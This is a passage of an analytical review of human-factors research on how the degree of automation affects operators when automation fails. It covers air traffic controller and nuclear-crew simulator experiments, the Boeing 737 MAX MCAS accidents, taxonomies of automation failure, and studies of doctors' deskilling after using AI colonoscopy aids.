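Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that, of the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students, only two tested people on something close to their own job. Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots, and another experiment tested air traffic controllers. The other two experiments recruited military personnel. Calhoun and colleagues' participants routed unmanned aircraft, which was not their speciality, and Cummings and Mitchell's worked on an imagined future mission.

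Most of the correlations from these four experiments are zero, but a zero may only mean that the experiment was too small to show a significant difference. Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three per condition. When the automation was unreliable, Calhoun's participants tended to be slower at higher levels (p = 0.16), but six people are too few to establish or rule out such a tendency.

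### Air traffic controllers

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman tested an aid that helped controllers find conflicts between aircraft. They simulated a future system in which pilots and controllers share decisions. All 20 participants were experienced, fully qualified controllers.

The controllers performed better with the aid than without it when the aid was reliable (p = 0.01). When it was unreliable, they tended to do better by hand, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). They met only one failure, which is closer to real work than the repeated failures in most experiments but provides very little data. The unreliable condition also always came last, so the experiment underestimates the loss in performance if the controllers had improved with practice by then, and exaggerates it if they were tired.

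The meta-analysis lists a correlation of zero for this experiment on all six of its measures, including routine performance, even though the reliable aid helped. Its authors may have used a different measure of performance. For situation awareness, they probably counted an indirect sign, since the experiment did not measure it directly.

Metzger and Parasuraman compared one aid with no aid. Their results are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but they can't show whether a later stage or a higher level of automation would have made performance under failure worse.

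An American simulation with certified controllers varied the amount of automation. With more automation, the controllers had lower situation awareness and a higher workload, and the assistant controller looked less at the radar and more at the decision-support tool. Where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated performance higher with more automation. The loss of awareness fits the theory, but the higher workload doesn't.

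### Eight crews in a nuclear control room

A full-scope simulator reproduces the control room and behaviour of a particular plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, used data from one to test for the lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear operators. According to their earlier slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), the data came from an experiment that researchers at the Halden laboratory in Norway ran in 2002, before anyone had formulated the concept of degree of automation.

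Nuclear plant operators work through written procedures step by step. In this experiment, a Computerized Operating Procedure System (COPS) helped them test the plant's pressure relief system. Eight crews of three worked with a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. Jamieson and Skraaning ranked the versions by profiling them across the stages of information processing, so the experiment compares overall degrees of automation and doesn't separate the effects of stage from those of level.

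Each session had three phases. The crew first spent about 30 minutes opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that each relief valve closed afterwards. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The right response was to close the block valve, a second valve on the same line.

A new disturbance then activated the relief system. If the crew did not close the block valve quickly, the temperature would fall rapidly and the plant would lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system again and exposed the same fault. Every crew did four variants of this scenario, one with each version of COPS. The variants differed in which valve stuck and what caused the disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a cooling pump.

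The researchers found that the degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload, but did affect responses to three questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Result with more automation | F(3, 63) | p | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | 2.68 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Cooperation with the automation | Worse | 14.69 | below 0.001 | 0.41 |
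| Out-of-the-loop difficulties | Worse | 5.12 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

The last column gives partial eta squared, the share of the relevant variation that goes with the degree of automation. It follows from the F value as 3*F* / (3*F* + 63). The slides print 0.30 for situation awareness, but that number belongs to a separate test for a straight-line trend. By the yardstick that the slides use for the two ratings, the awareness effect is the smallest of the three. (The slides also print p = 0.01 for cooperation, but an F value of 14.69 implies a far smaller p.)

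The 63 error degrees of freedom in the F test correspond to 22 operators, each in four conditions. The analysis therefore treats operators as independent, although those in the same crew faced the same events and talked to each other. This probably makes all three results look more certain than they are.

### Five objections and the replies

Wickens and colleagues argued in the same issue of *Human Factors* that the experiment was not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that their sceptical conclusion stood, and defended it again in 2023 and 2024.

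#### A stuck valve and a working aid

Wickens and colleagues objected that the aid had kept working when the plant failed. In a proper test, COPS would have stopped, suggested a wrong step or left out a critical fact about the relief system. They thought a more automated aid might even help a crew manage a plant fault, as long as the aid worked.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the stuck valve also halted the automation. COPS sent a reset signal, but one relief valve stayed open, so the conditions for the next step were not met. A crew in this position has lost the automation's help even if no component of COPS is broken. A 2024 commentary accepted the other four objections but rejected this one, because many real failures begin outside the automation.

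The event was a realistic failure, as the reply says, but it tests only a narrow part of the theory. COPS stopped in a situation it couldn't handle. The crews did not have to resist a wrong recommendation, and closing the block valve seems to have been a response to the fault, not a task that COPS had done for them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about automation bias or the return to manual work.

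Jamieson and Skraaning had also classified the experiment differently in a table they published in 2018. They entered its task performance as *routine* performance, with a correlation of zero, and left the column for the return to manual work empty. This agrees with the view of Wickens and colleagues that the aid was working.

If the aid did work as intended, however, a higher degree of automation should have improved the crews' performance, and no improvement appeared. Reclassifying the event therefore removes evidence against the predicted loss under failure but adds evidence against the predicted routine benefit. The strength of this evidence depends on whether eight crews were enough to detect either effect.

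#### Knowing which readings matter

The researchers measured operators' awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight process parameters from 1 to 6. The researchers then scored each rating only as agreeing or disagreeing with plant experts.

Wickens and colleagues argued that this partly measures general knowledge of the system. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The theory concerns knowledge of the system's current state, because operators need it to respond to a failure.

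*The Harder They Fall?* calls the criticism inconsistent, because the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning later added that the questionnaire, IPAQ, grew out of eye-movement research at Halden. In two studies, a measure of whether operators looked at the important parts of the displays had correlated with an established awareness test, with a magnitude of about 0.5. Scoring the eye movements took too much labour, so the laboratory developed IPAQ to capture some of the same information without interrupting the operators.

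The charge of inconsistency is fair and weakens the meta-analysis, but it doesn't strengthen the case for IPAQ. The correlations are for the eye-movement measure, and they don't show that a questionnaire developed from it is valid. Operators also answered the questionnaire at the end of a session, after the stuck valve had caused trouble in three phases, so an operator who had been confused for most of the scenario could still have learned which readings mattered.

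The same people worked in every condition, so the confidence intervals for the four versions include stable differences between people, which the comparison itself removes. Overlap between those intervals, which critics have also cited against the result, is therefore no reason to dismiss it. The result may well be real, but it shows that operators using more automation agreed more with experts about what was important, not that they knew more about the state of the plant. By contrast, in experiments in China on paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, situation awareness fell as automation increased, while performance improved and workload decreased.

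#### The operators' own ratings

Operators reported poorer cooperation with the automation and more out-of-the-loop difficulties as the degree of automation rose. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted these ratings because the ratings did not fit their argument, even though the questions addressed the theory more directly than anything else in the study.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lumberjack model predicts awareness, workload and performance, not how people feel about their cooperation with a machine. They add that the operators may have disliked the automation or found it unfamiliar, and that such opinions are not reliable enough to replace experiments.

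They are right that the ratings can't establish a loss of performance. But when operators report difficulty following an automated procedure, that is evidence about the process that is supposed to cause the loss. The ratings are also statistically stronger than the awareness result, which Jamieson and Skraaning present as contradicting the model. Both results come from questionnaires and may reflect something other than what their labels suggest, so it would be inconsistent to give considerable weight to only one of them.

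Experienced operators may also notice a risk before it affects their performance. They manage their workload by changing methods, postponing tasks or accepting a less thorough solution. A crew that finds the automation hard to follow can compensate while it has time to spare, and fail only when something else goes wrong. If so, the ratings would be an early warning, but the experiment had no busier condition to test this.

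#### Too few crews

Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. Wickens and colleagues argued that researchers who claim an effect is absent have to show that they could have detected it.

Suppose the eight crews were equally fast, on average, with the manual version and the most automated one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would still extend 0.84 standard deviations in each direction, where the standard deviation is that of the difference across crews. If that standard deviation were 60 seconds, the data would be compatible with automation slowing crews by up to 50 seconds or speeding them up by as much.

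Griffiths and colleagues found a delay of 0.46 standard deviations in students. With eight crews, an effect of that size would reach significance only about one time in five. A test for a steady trend across all four versions would detect it slightly more often. The experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, so it can show that a very large loss is unlikely, but not that a moderate one is.

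In *The Harder They Fall?*, Jamieson and Skraaning responded that statistical power shouldn't be calculated from results already obtained. That is a sound point, but it doesn't make the sample larger. They also added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The degree of automation again had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and they reported a power of 0.94 for this analysis.

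The larger analysis is the best of their replies to the five objections because it provides new evidence. But its statistical power depends on the assumed size of the effect. A simple comparison with a 94% chance of detecting one effect has only about a 42% chance of detecting an effect half as large. If the extra scenarios came from the same crews, they made each crew's average more precise without adding crews. Jamieson and Skraaning's data are compatible with their suspicion that any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small, but don't establish it.

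The theory also predicts that operators will respond worst to the first failure. All the scenarios included a stuck relief valve, so crews could expect one after their first session. With eight crews and four versions, only about two crews met the fault for the first time with any one version. Jamieson and Skraaning say that the solution did not become routine, because some crews never found it and the others varied in how long they took to apply it. This suggests that later sessions were not too easy, but the fault may still have stopped surprising the crews.

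#### No measure of routine performance

As Wickens and colleagues point out, the study did not measure performance while the automation was working normally, so its results can't be used to compare routine gains with losses under failure.

The missing measure prevents a test of the full lumberjack effect, but the failure results are still worth considering because they bear on the prediction that matters most for safety. The event and the number of crews limit those results more than the missing measure does.

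### Evidence for no effect

When an ordinary significance test finds no difference, it doesn't measure how strongly the data support there being none. A 2024 commentary therefore recommended Bayesian tests for future studies of experts and for reanalysing the existing ones. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the data were ten times as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative. On the commentary's scale, a factor above 3 is weak evidence, above 5 moderate and above 10 strong.

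Even with a Bayesian test, though, a small experiment would give little evidence of no effect. If crews use two versions and do exactly as well on average with both, the result supports no effect as strongly as possible. Even then, eight crews give a Bayes factor of 2.97, just short of weak evidence, under the common default assumption that half of the plausible effects are smaller than 0.71 standard deviations. It takes 29 crews to reach 5 and 124 to reach 10. Few laboratories could recruit that many licensed crews.

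Jamieson and Skraaning are wary of the method because the assumption about plausible effects can be subjective. The example supports their concern, because the data from the same eight crews give a factor of only 1.9 if we instead assume that half of the plausible effects are smaller than 0.35 standard deviations. Small effects are hard to distinguish from no effect, so researchers who expect them need more data to show that an effect is absent. Still, a Bayesian analysis makes this assumption explicit, and it would show whether the null results from Halden are evidence against an effect or merely uninformative.

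### Other experiments in nuclear simulators

The 2018 slides describe three more studies, which Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed to see whether the pattern extended beyond one experiment.

In a test of automated procedures at a simulator of the French company EDF, also in 2002, participants did routine work more efficiently with more automation (p < 0.014). The degree of automation had no effect on performance under failure, awareness or workload. The evidence for this apparent gain without a drawback is limited, because the published F value, with 2 and 10 degrees of freedom, implies only six participants in three conditions. One slide describes them as mostly engineers working alone, but a later table describes them as licensed operators.

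In 2009, operators at Halden supervised automation that took a plant from a cold start to 50% power and carried out basic monitoring, and they had to support it when systems failed. The researchers searched performance scores, videos, simulator logs and interviews for moments when operators had lost track. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which operators had stayed in the loop. After experts reviewed the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses were absent. The experiment varied the displays, staffing, transparency and difficulty of the scenarios. It suggests that professionals can cope with a great deal of automation, but the slides give no comparison with a lower degree of automation, so they don't show whether professionals cope equally well with more and less.

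In the remaining study, from 1998, experts had classified six realistic scenarios as involving high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by measuring how often and for how long automatic controllers, safety devices and programs had been active, and how often operators had replaced them by hand. They found that almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula.

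The researchers wondered whether the level of automation was an abstraction with no basis in real work. Their finding supports a narrower conclusion, because their formulas measured how busy the automation was during a scenario, whereas the degree of automation describes which functions a design takes over. An emergency device that acts once in an hour can have more authority than a controller that adjusts a valve all day. The attempt still shows how hard it is to apply the ranking to a plant with many automatic devices, where no one has built four clearly distinct versions of a single aid.

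### Whether experts respond like students

Experts could respond differently from students for reasons largely unrelated to a simulator's realism. In most laboratory studies, the automation fails at random a fixed number of times, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. In aviation and defence, reliability often depends on the situation. An experienced controller may know that an aid is less reliable in bad weather or with climbing aircraft, and check it more carefully then. Experts also work in crews and follow procedures that prescribe some of the checks.

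Long experience with reliable automation is a disadvantage for professionals, because it gives them more reason to stop checking than students have with an aid they first used that morning. A simulator session with licensed operators captures their skill but not the uneventful years before a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning treat the lumberjack model as a universal prediction, which a few well-conducted studies in realistic settings can put in doubt. Its defenders say that more automation makes a poor response more likely, not certain. That reading is reasonable, but it still implies that average performance across many crews should fall as automation increases. A large experiment that found no such fall would count against the model, though an experiment with only eight crews can miss it.

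The results may also differ because the types of failure differed. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots were experts in a full simulator, and they still did worse with wrong advice than with no aid. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers tended to do worse when the aid was unreliable. The nuclear crews faced automation that had stopped, and showed no measurable loss. Professional skill may protect people better against automation that stops than against automation that misleads them. Three experiments with different tasks can't establish this, but they make it risky to generalize about whether experts show the effect.

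A direct comparison would give students and professionals the same task and the same failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a step towards this after three baseline experiments, when it decided to use formerly licensed operators to check its method and find out how far the findings generalised. That work compared an analogue full-scope simulator with a digital one for part of the task, so it provides evidence about whether novices can stand in for operators, but not about the degree of automation.

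### Later studies

Later simulator studies have added professionals, realistic tasks or controlled changes of level, but rarely all of these together. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (2020) tested 14 professional Italian controllers in a realistic simulation of the airspace around an airport. The researchers recorded the controllers' brain activity to measure vigilance as they worked with a highly automated system and with a reduced version that left most tasks to them. Because the two versions differed in how many tasks were automated, the experiment does not isolate the effect of stage or level. It also did not examine how controllers respond to a failure.

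*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) isolated the level of automation more cleanly. Participants carried out an emergency procedure in a nuclear simulator. Under "management by consent", the automation performed each action once they approved it. Under "management by exception", it ran almost by itself and prompted them only for critical decisions.

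Participants responded faster to a second task at the higher level (10.1 seconds instead of 12.5), which suggests that they had more spare capacity. But they also felt more time pressure (an average rating of 28 out of 100 instead of 19), and their overall workload ratings did not differ significantly. Automation that sets its own pace may make people feel hurried even when it leaves them less to do. However, the participants were novice students and the study concerned workload and trust, so no one has yet tested a change of level in a realistic simulator with professionals and a failure.

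*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) did include malfunctions. Participants handled dense air traffic, with up to three conflicts at once, in three eight-minute phases: high automation, then tools like those controllers use today, then high automation that malfunctioned. The high-automation phases added several tools at once, including one that resolved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds, so the stage and the amount of automation changed together. The study had no phase in which the simpler tools malfunctioned, so it can show how people respond when a high degree of automation fails, but not whether they would have coped better with a lower one. Since the malfunctions always came last, fatigue or practice could also have influenced the results.

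## Accidents and systems in use

Accident reports describe real failures rather than staged ones. The operators were professionals with lives at stake, and most had years of experience with automation that worked. The reports are good evidence that a problem can occur outside the laboratory, but much weaker evidence that a higher degree of automation makes it more harmful.

In a 2024 commentary defending the lumberjack effect, Endsley classified 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron had listed. By her count, the crew was out of the loop or had poor situation awareness in 58% of them. In 27% the crew was confused about what the automation was doing, and in about a third the crew had trouble directing it. Some cases involved more than one of these problems. Endsley concluded that the difficulties found in laboratories also affect experienced operators in complex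 work.

The list supports that conclusion, but it has no comparison group. The number of accidents with a given kind of automation is

accidents = *N* × *p* × *q*,

where *N* is the number of flights, *p* the probability that the automation fails on a flight, and *q* the probability that such a failure ends in an accident. The lumberjack effect is a claim about *q*, while a list of accidents gives only the product. Suppose that 20 of the 26 accidents had involved a high-degree system and 6 a low-degree one, and that both failed equally often per flight. If both had also flown equally often, *q* would be 3.3 times as high for the high-degree system. If the high-degree system had made 90% of the flights, *q* would be 2.7 times as high for the low-degree one. (The split is invented.)

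Failures that a crew handled well seldom lead to a full investigation, and a flight on which automation prevented an error usually leaves no record. Accidents therefore provide almost no evidence about routine performance. The same gap affects Endsley's contrast between two kinds of automation in cars. She cited new crashes involving cars that automate continuous control, and benefits from aids that improve drivers' awareness. This evidence doesn't establish a difference between late and early stages, because a crash count doesn't give the crash rate, and benefits in normal driving don't show how drivers cope when an aid fails.

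Accidents also have several causes. Skraaning and Jamieson describe Roth's analysis of the Fukushima nuclear accidents, where interactions between automatic components led to different outcomes in similar plants struck by the same disaster. An investigator who compared only two of those plants could easily have attributed the difference to the operators.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A single accident can still show how a failure unfolded and which part of the theory it fits. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in 2019. *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) analyses the automation involved and cites the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash.

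The MAX had a system called MCAS, which automated all four stages. It pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall, in which a wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. MCAS acted if a sensor's reading of this angle exceeded a threshold while the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It then adjusted the trim, the setting that balances the aircraft, towards nose-down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as the conditions held.

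| Stage | What the automation did | What happened in the accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Measured the wing's angle to the air | The sensor gave a false reading |
| Information analysis | Compared the reading with a threshold | It indicated a stall that was not happening |
| Decision and action selection | Checked the other conditions and selected nose-down trim | It selected an action that the aircraft did not need |
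| Action implementation | Moved the trim | It pushed the nose down, repeatedly |

The sensor's reading was wrong from the start of the flight. At first the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, because MCAS could not act until the flaps were in and the autopilot was off. But other functions used the same sensor, so the captain's instruments showed an altitude more than 200 feet too low and a speed 13 knots too low. The captain also got a low-airspeed warning and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. By the time MCAS acted, the pilots were already trying to diagnose several problems. Boeing's designers and test pilots had expected a crew to recognise an MCAS failure as runaway trim and follow the runaway-trim checklist.

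MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, so the pilots were flying by hand, and they had too much to do. The first link in the causal chain, from less work to less checking, therefore doesn't fit this case. The accidents bear on two other parts of the theory: whether operators know what the automation is doing, and whether automation that acts can cause harm before anyone corrects it. The pilots' instruments did not show the angle that MCAS was using. According to van Paassen and colleagues, a person who had watched that signal would have concluded the sensor was broken, because an aircraft can't climb normally while stalling.

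The same false reading triggered both the stick shaker, which only warned, and MCAS, which acted. The aircraft kept climbing despite the false warning, and crashed after MCAS began to move the trim. This rough comparison of two stages of automation under one fault suggests that a wrong action can be more dangerous than a wrong warning, even if the crew is equally attentive. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because the warnings had already overloaded the pilots by the time MCAS acted.

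Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if the aircraft's two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees and it has not already acted during the same event. The new version automates the same four stages and still acts without the pilots' approval, so its degree of automation is about the same. The most important change is that one faulty sensor should no longer set it off, and the degree of automation does not reflect this.

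A Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam in 2009 fits the attention link better. The automatic throttle wrongly entered the mode meant for the last moments before touchdown and reduced power, while the autopilot kept the aircraft on its descent path until the aircraft stalled. A pilot holding the path by hand would have had to keep raising the nose as the speed fell, and might have noticed the loss of speed sooner. That would agree with Kessel and Wickens's finding that people detect changes better when they steer, but the accident doesn't establish what such a pilot would have done.

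### A taxonomy of automation failure

It is debatable whether MCAS failed, because it responded to the reading it received as its designers had programmed it to. Skraaning and Jamieson, the critics of the lumberjack effect who had studied the nuclear crews, took up this problem in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. After examining several airline accidents, they argued that experimenters mostly stage one simple event, a sudden and unexplained loss of function, while real failures are more varied. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published the paper with fifteen commentaries in a 2024 special issue.

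Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a taxonomy of failure mechanisms, the characteristic ways in which components, software and operators work badly, individually or together. It has three categories of automation failure and a separate one for errors by people and organisations. The examples below come from accidents that Mumaw compiled in a commentary and that they then classified.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
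|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A part of the automation, or something it needs, stops working | Midwest Express 490: ice on the instruments left the aircraft without a reliable airspeed |
| Systemic failure | Parts interact badly, or the automation operates outside the conditions it was designed for | Air Transat 236: active automation hid the failure of a component |
| Interaction breakdown | Operators can't tell what the automation is doing, or authority is badly divided | Asiana 214: the automation was in an unexpected or hidden mode |
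| Slip or misconception | People misuse or misunderstand the automation, often because of poor training or design | Eastern 401: the crew switched off an automatic function by accident |

An accident can involve more than one mechanism. The Turkish Airlines crash counts as a systemic failure because the automation worked as intended but outside the conditions it was designed for. It also counts as an interaction breakdown because it involved a hidden mode. The categories depend on the mechanism, not its effect on the operator. A programming error and a hidden mode may surprise the operator equally, but designers usually create a hidden mode on purpose, even if unwisely, and never intend the error.

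In one of the commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez tested the claim about experiments by reviewing 164 studies of automation in road vehicles. They could place 93 failure events in the taxonomy. Of these, 88% involved unexpected or hidden modes, and about a fifth were situations in which the driver had to take over, possibly because of an elementary failure. Only two studies used a systemic failure. Skraaning and Jamieson were right that the range of failures is narrow, and it leaves out most of what went wrong in the MAX. But sudden loss of function was not the near-universal choice they had suspected, at least in driving research.

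### The replies

Endsley objected that the taxonomy mixes causes with effects. For instance, it lists accidental deactivation under slips, although a poor interface may have caused the slip. She preferred a model that shows the barriers between a failure and an accident, such as training, display design and company policy. She also pointed out that nobody had shown that operators respond differently to each category.

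Skraaning and Jamieson responded that the taxonomy is meant to sort mechanisms and does not need to explain them. They conceded that they had no evidence that operators respond differently to different kinds of failure, and said they were now using the Halden simulator to test whether systemic failures cause operators difficulty. If operators respond in much the same way to every kind of failure, experiments on the lumberjack effect in which an aid stops working can represent the other kinds. The 1968 autopilot experiment gives some reason to doubt that operators do respond alike, since pilots missed dead failures much more often than drifts.

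Van Paassen and colleagues offered a different classification, based on how the automation works. They borrowed a distinction that Jens Rasmussen had drawn between practised skill, rule-following and reasoning from knowledge. Automation has counterparts to the first two: it senses and controls continuously, and it starts set actions when certain conditions hold. From this they derived four classes of failure:

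- A basic failure is a breakdown in hardware, data or power, such as a broken sensor.
- In a design-induced failure, the automation follows its rules in a situation that its designers did not foresee. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in 2024, a device opened the cockpit door because of the pressure loss, as intended, and the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.
- In a coordination failure, operators can't follow or override the automation. Some cars brake for obstacles that aren't there, for example, and the driver has no quick way to cancel the braking.
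- A systemic failure arises from several automatic functions acting at once, as in the Turkish Airlines crash.

Skraaning and Jamieson found these classes intuitive and used some of the distinctions to revise their taxonomy, although they thought the link to Rasmussen's levels did not hold for the last two. The classes also overlap. On a Qantas flight in 2008, the electronics mislabelled some data, and the resulting errors were too brief for the checks to detect. Van Paassen and colleagues describe this as a basic failure combined with a design flaw.

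The more important difference is how they judge whether automation has failed. They ask whether the people in charge can still control the outcome and achieve their goals. By that standard, MCAS failed, whether or not an engineer would count the sensor as part of the system.

Mumaw doubted that human-factors specialists should define failures. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), he argued that their main job is to specify how an interface shows what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed and still leads to a safety event. Skraaning and Jamieson called this view needlessly self-limiting, but it fits Trapsilawati's result with the side-view display.

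### How the definition decides what counts as a test

Participants in this debate use three definitions of failure. Under the narrowest, automation fails only when it stops or gives wrong output itself. A functional definition, close to that of van Paassen and colleagues, includes any loss of support and any action against the operator's goals. The third, which Skraaning and Jamieson attribute to Sebok and Wickens, includes anything the operator did not expect.

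| Event | Automation stops or errs | Operator loses support or control | Operator is surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conflict aid recommends a turn into a third aircraft | Failure | Failure | Failure, unless the operator has learned to expect such errors |
| MCAS acts on a false reading | Depends on whether the sensor is part of the automation | Failure | Failure |
| A stuck valve halts an automated procedure in a nuclear plant | No failure | Failure | Failure, at least the first time |
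| A hospital switches off an aid as planned | No failure | Failure | No failure |

The third row is the nuclear simulator study, the best-known null result among professionals. Wickens and colleagues can reject it as a test of the lumberjack effect under the narrow definition. Under the definition attributed to Sebok and Wickens, it would qualify, and so count against the effect, unless the crews had come to expect the procedure to stop.

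Another problem with defining failure by surprise is that it makes the link between poor situation awareness and failure partly true by definition. Operators with good awareness anticipate more of what the automation does, so fewer events surprise them, and most events counted as failures are ones in which awareness was poor. A higher degree of automation may also bring more modes and therefore more surprises. This would raise *p*, the probability of a failure, but it would not be evidence that operators handle each failure worse.

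Skraaning and Jamieson rejected the broadest definition of automation failure because, if every unwanted outcome counts, researchers can no longer agree on what they are studying. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) also discusses how the concept reaches its limits as the boundaries of the system expand, but argues for keeping several definitions. Keeping several is workable as long as experimenters name the failure mechanism before they see the results and use the same mechanism at every degree of automation.

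### Doctors who lose a familiar aid

Hospitals can count ordinary successes and misses, which accident reports leave out. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to mark suspected growths on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues examined how colonoscopies performed without this aid changed after doctors had become used to it.

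Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that the data came from four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced the AI aid in late 2021 and then did some examinations with it and some without. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the aid was introduced, and in 22.4% of unaided examinations afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

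The aid automates an early stage, information acquisition with some analysis. It directs the doctor's attention to part of the image and classifies what is there as a likely growth, but the doctor still decides what the growth is and whether to remove it. If the aid caused the fall, people can do worse after losing automation that is well below the critical boundary. But the study compares an aid with no aid, so it can't show whether a later-stage aid would have done more harm.

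#### Lost skill and lost awareness

A loss of situation awareness can't explain this result. The doctors knew the aid was off and inspected the whole bowel themselves, and using the aid on one patient does not reduce what a doctor knows about the next. Whatever lowered detection must have carried over between examinations. It could have been a weaker ability to spot adenomas, a habit of waiting for the marker, or less effort when the aid was off.

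These explanations have different remedies, since a reminder may be enough to break a habit, but restoring a skill takes practice. A habit seems somewhat more likely here, because the doctors had used the aid for only a few months and were still doing some examinations without it. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less over the image while an aid was running. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori cited this finding as a possible sign of complacency, but the study does not show that the narrower search persists once the aid is off.

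In the journal letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguished automation bias from what they called skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the markers may get less practice at searching and give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the aid is absent or wrong.

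#### Weaknesses of the comparison

The study is observational. It reports a fall between examinations done before the aid was introduced and those done after, but use of the aid was randomized only within the later period. The patients, the reasons for their examinations or the doctors' workload could have changed between the two periods. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned for this reason against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

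Differences in the patients' age and sex are unlikely to explain the drop in detection. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27% (odds ratio 0.73) before adjustment for age and sex, and by 31% (odds ratio 0.69) after it. Factors that the researchers did not measure could still explain the result. Fortune (2025) reported that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected over-reliance on the aid. He and his co-authors later described the work as "hypothesis-generating". Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, likewise concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

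If the fall is real, estimates of the aid's routine benefit may also be too high. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which a similar aid raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors examining the unaided group in such a trial may already search less well because they use the aid with other patients. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of examinations with an aid. The aid would seem to add 7.6 percentage points to the later Polish rate of 22.4%, but only 1.6 to the original rate of 28.4%.

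#### A Norwegian trial without a measurable loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI aid. It counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, so this measure is broader than one that counts only adenomas.

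| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

Neither group did measurably worse after losing the aid. Both intervals exclude the Polish estimate of 0.69 but include smaller losses. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement after the aid was removed disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors, partly because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, and their last-phase examinations came on average 17 months after their first-phase ones, so growing experience could have hidden a loss.

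The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the aid, so their result is a weak test of the trade-off, as is the result for the second aid in the space-capsule experiment. The inexperienced doctors' result is more interesting because they clearly benefited in routine use and still showed no loss when that benefit ended.

Training with an aid may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with one later had better quality measures when working independently. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

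In all these studies, the doctors knew when the aid had been removed. If an aid is running but misses a growth, a doctor who waits for the marker could do worse than one who knows that no marker will come. None of the studies varied the stage or level of automation, though colonoscopy would suit such a comparison. The Norwegian doctors had an aid that marks polyps but not the related software that helps to diagnose them. Hospitals could randomly assign doctors to the marking aid alone or to a version that also recommends which growths to remove, and schedule regular examinations without either. Van de Sande and colleagues already want hospitals to schedule regular practice without AI and to record performance with and without it separately.
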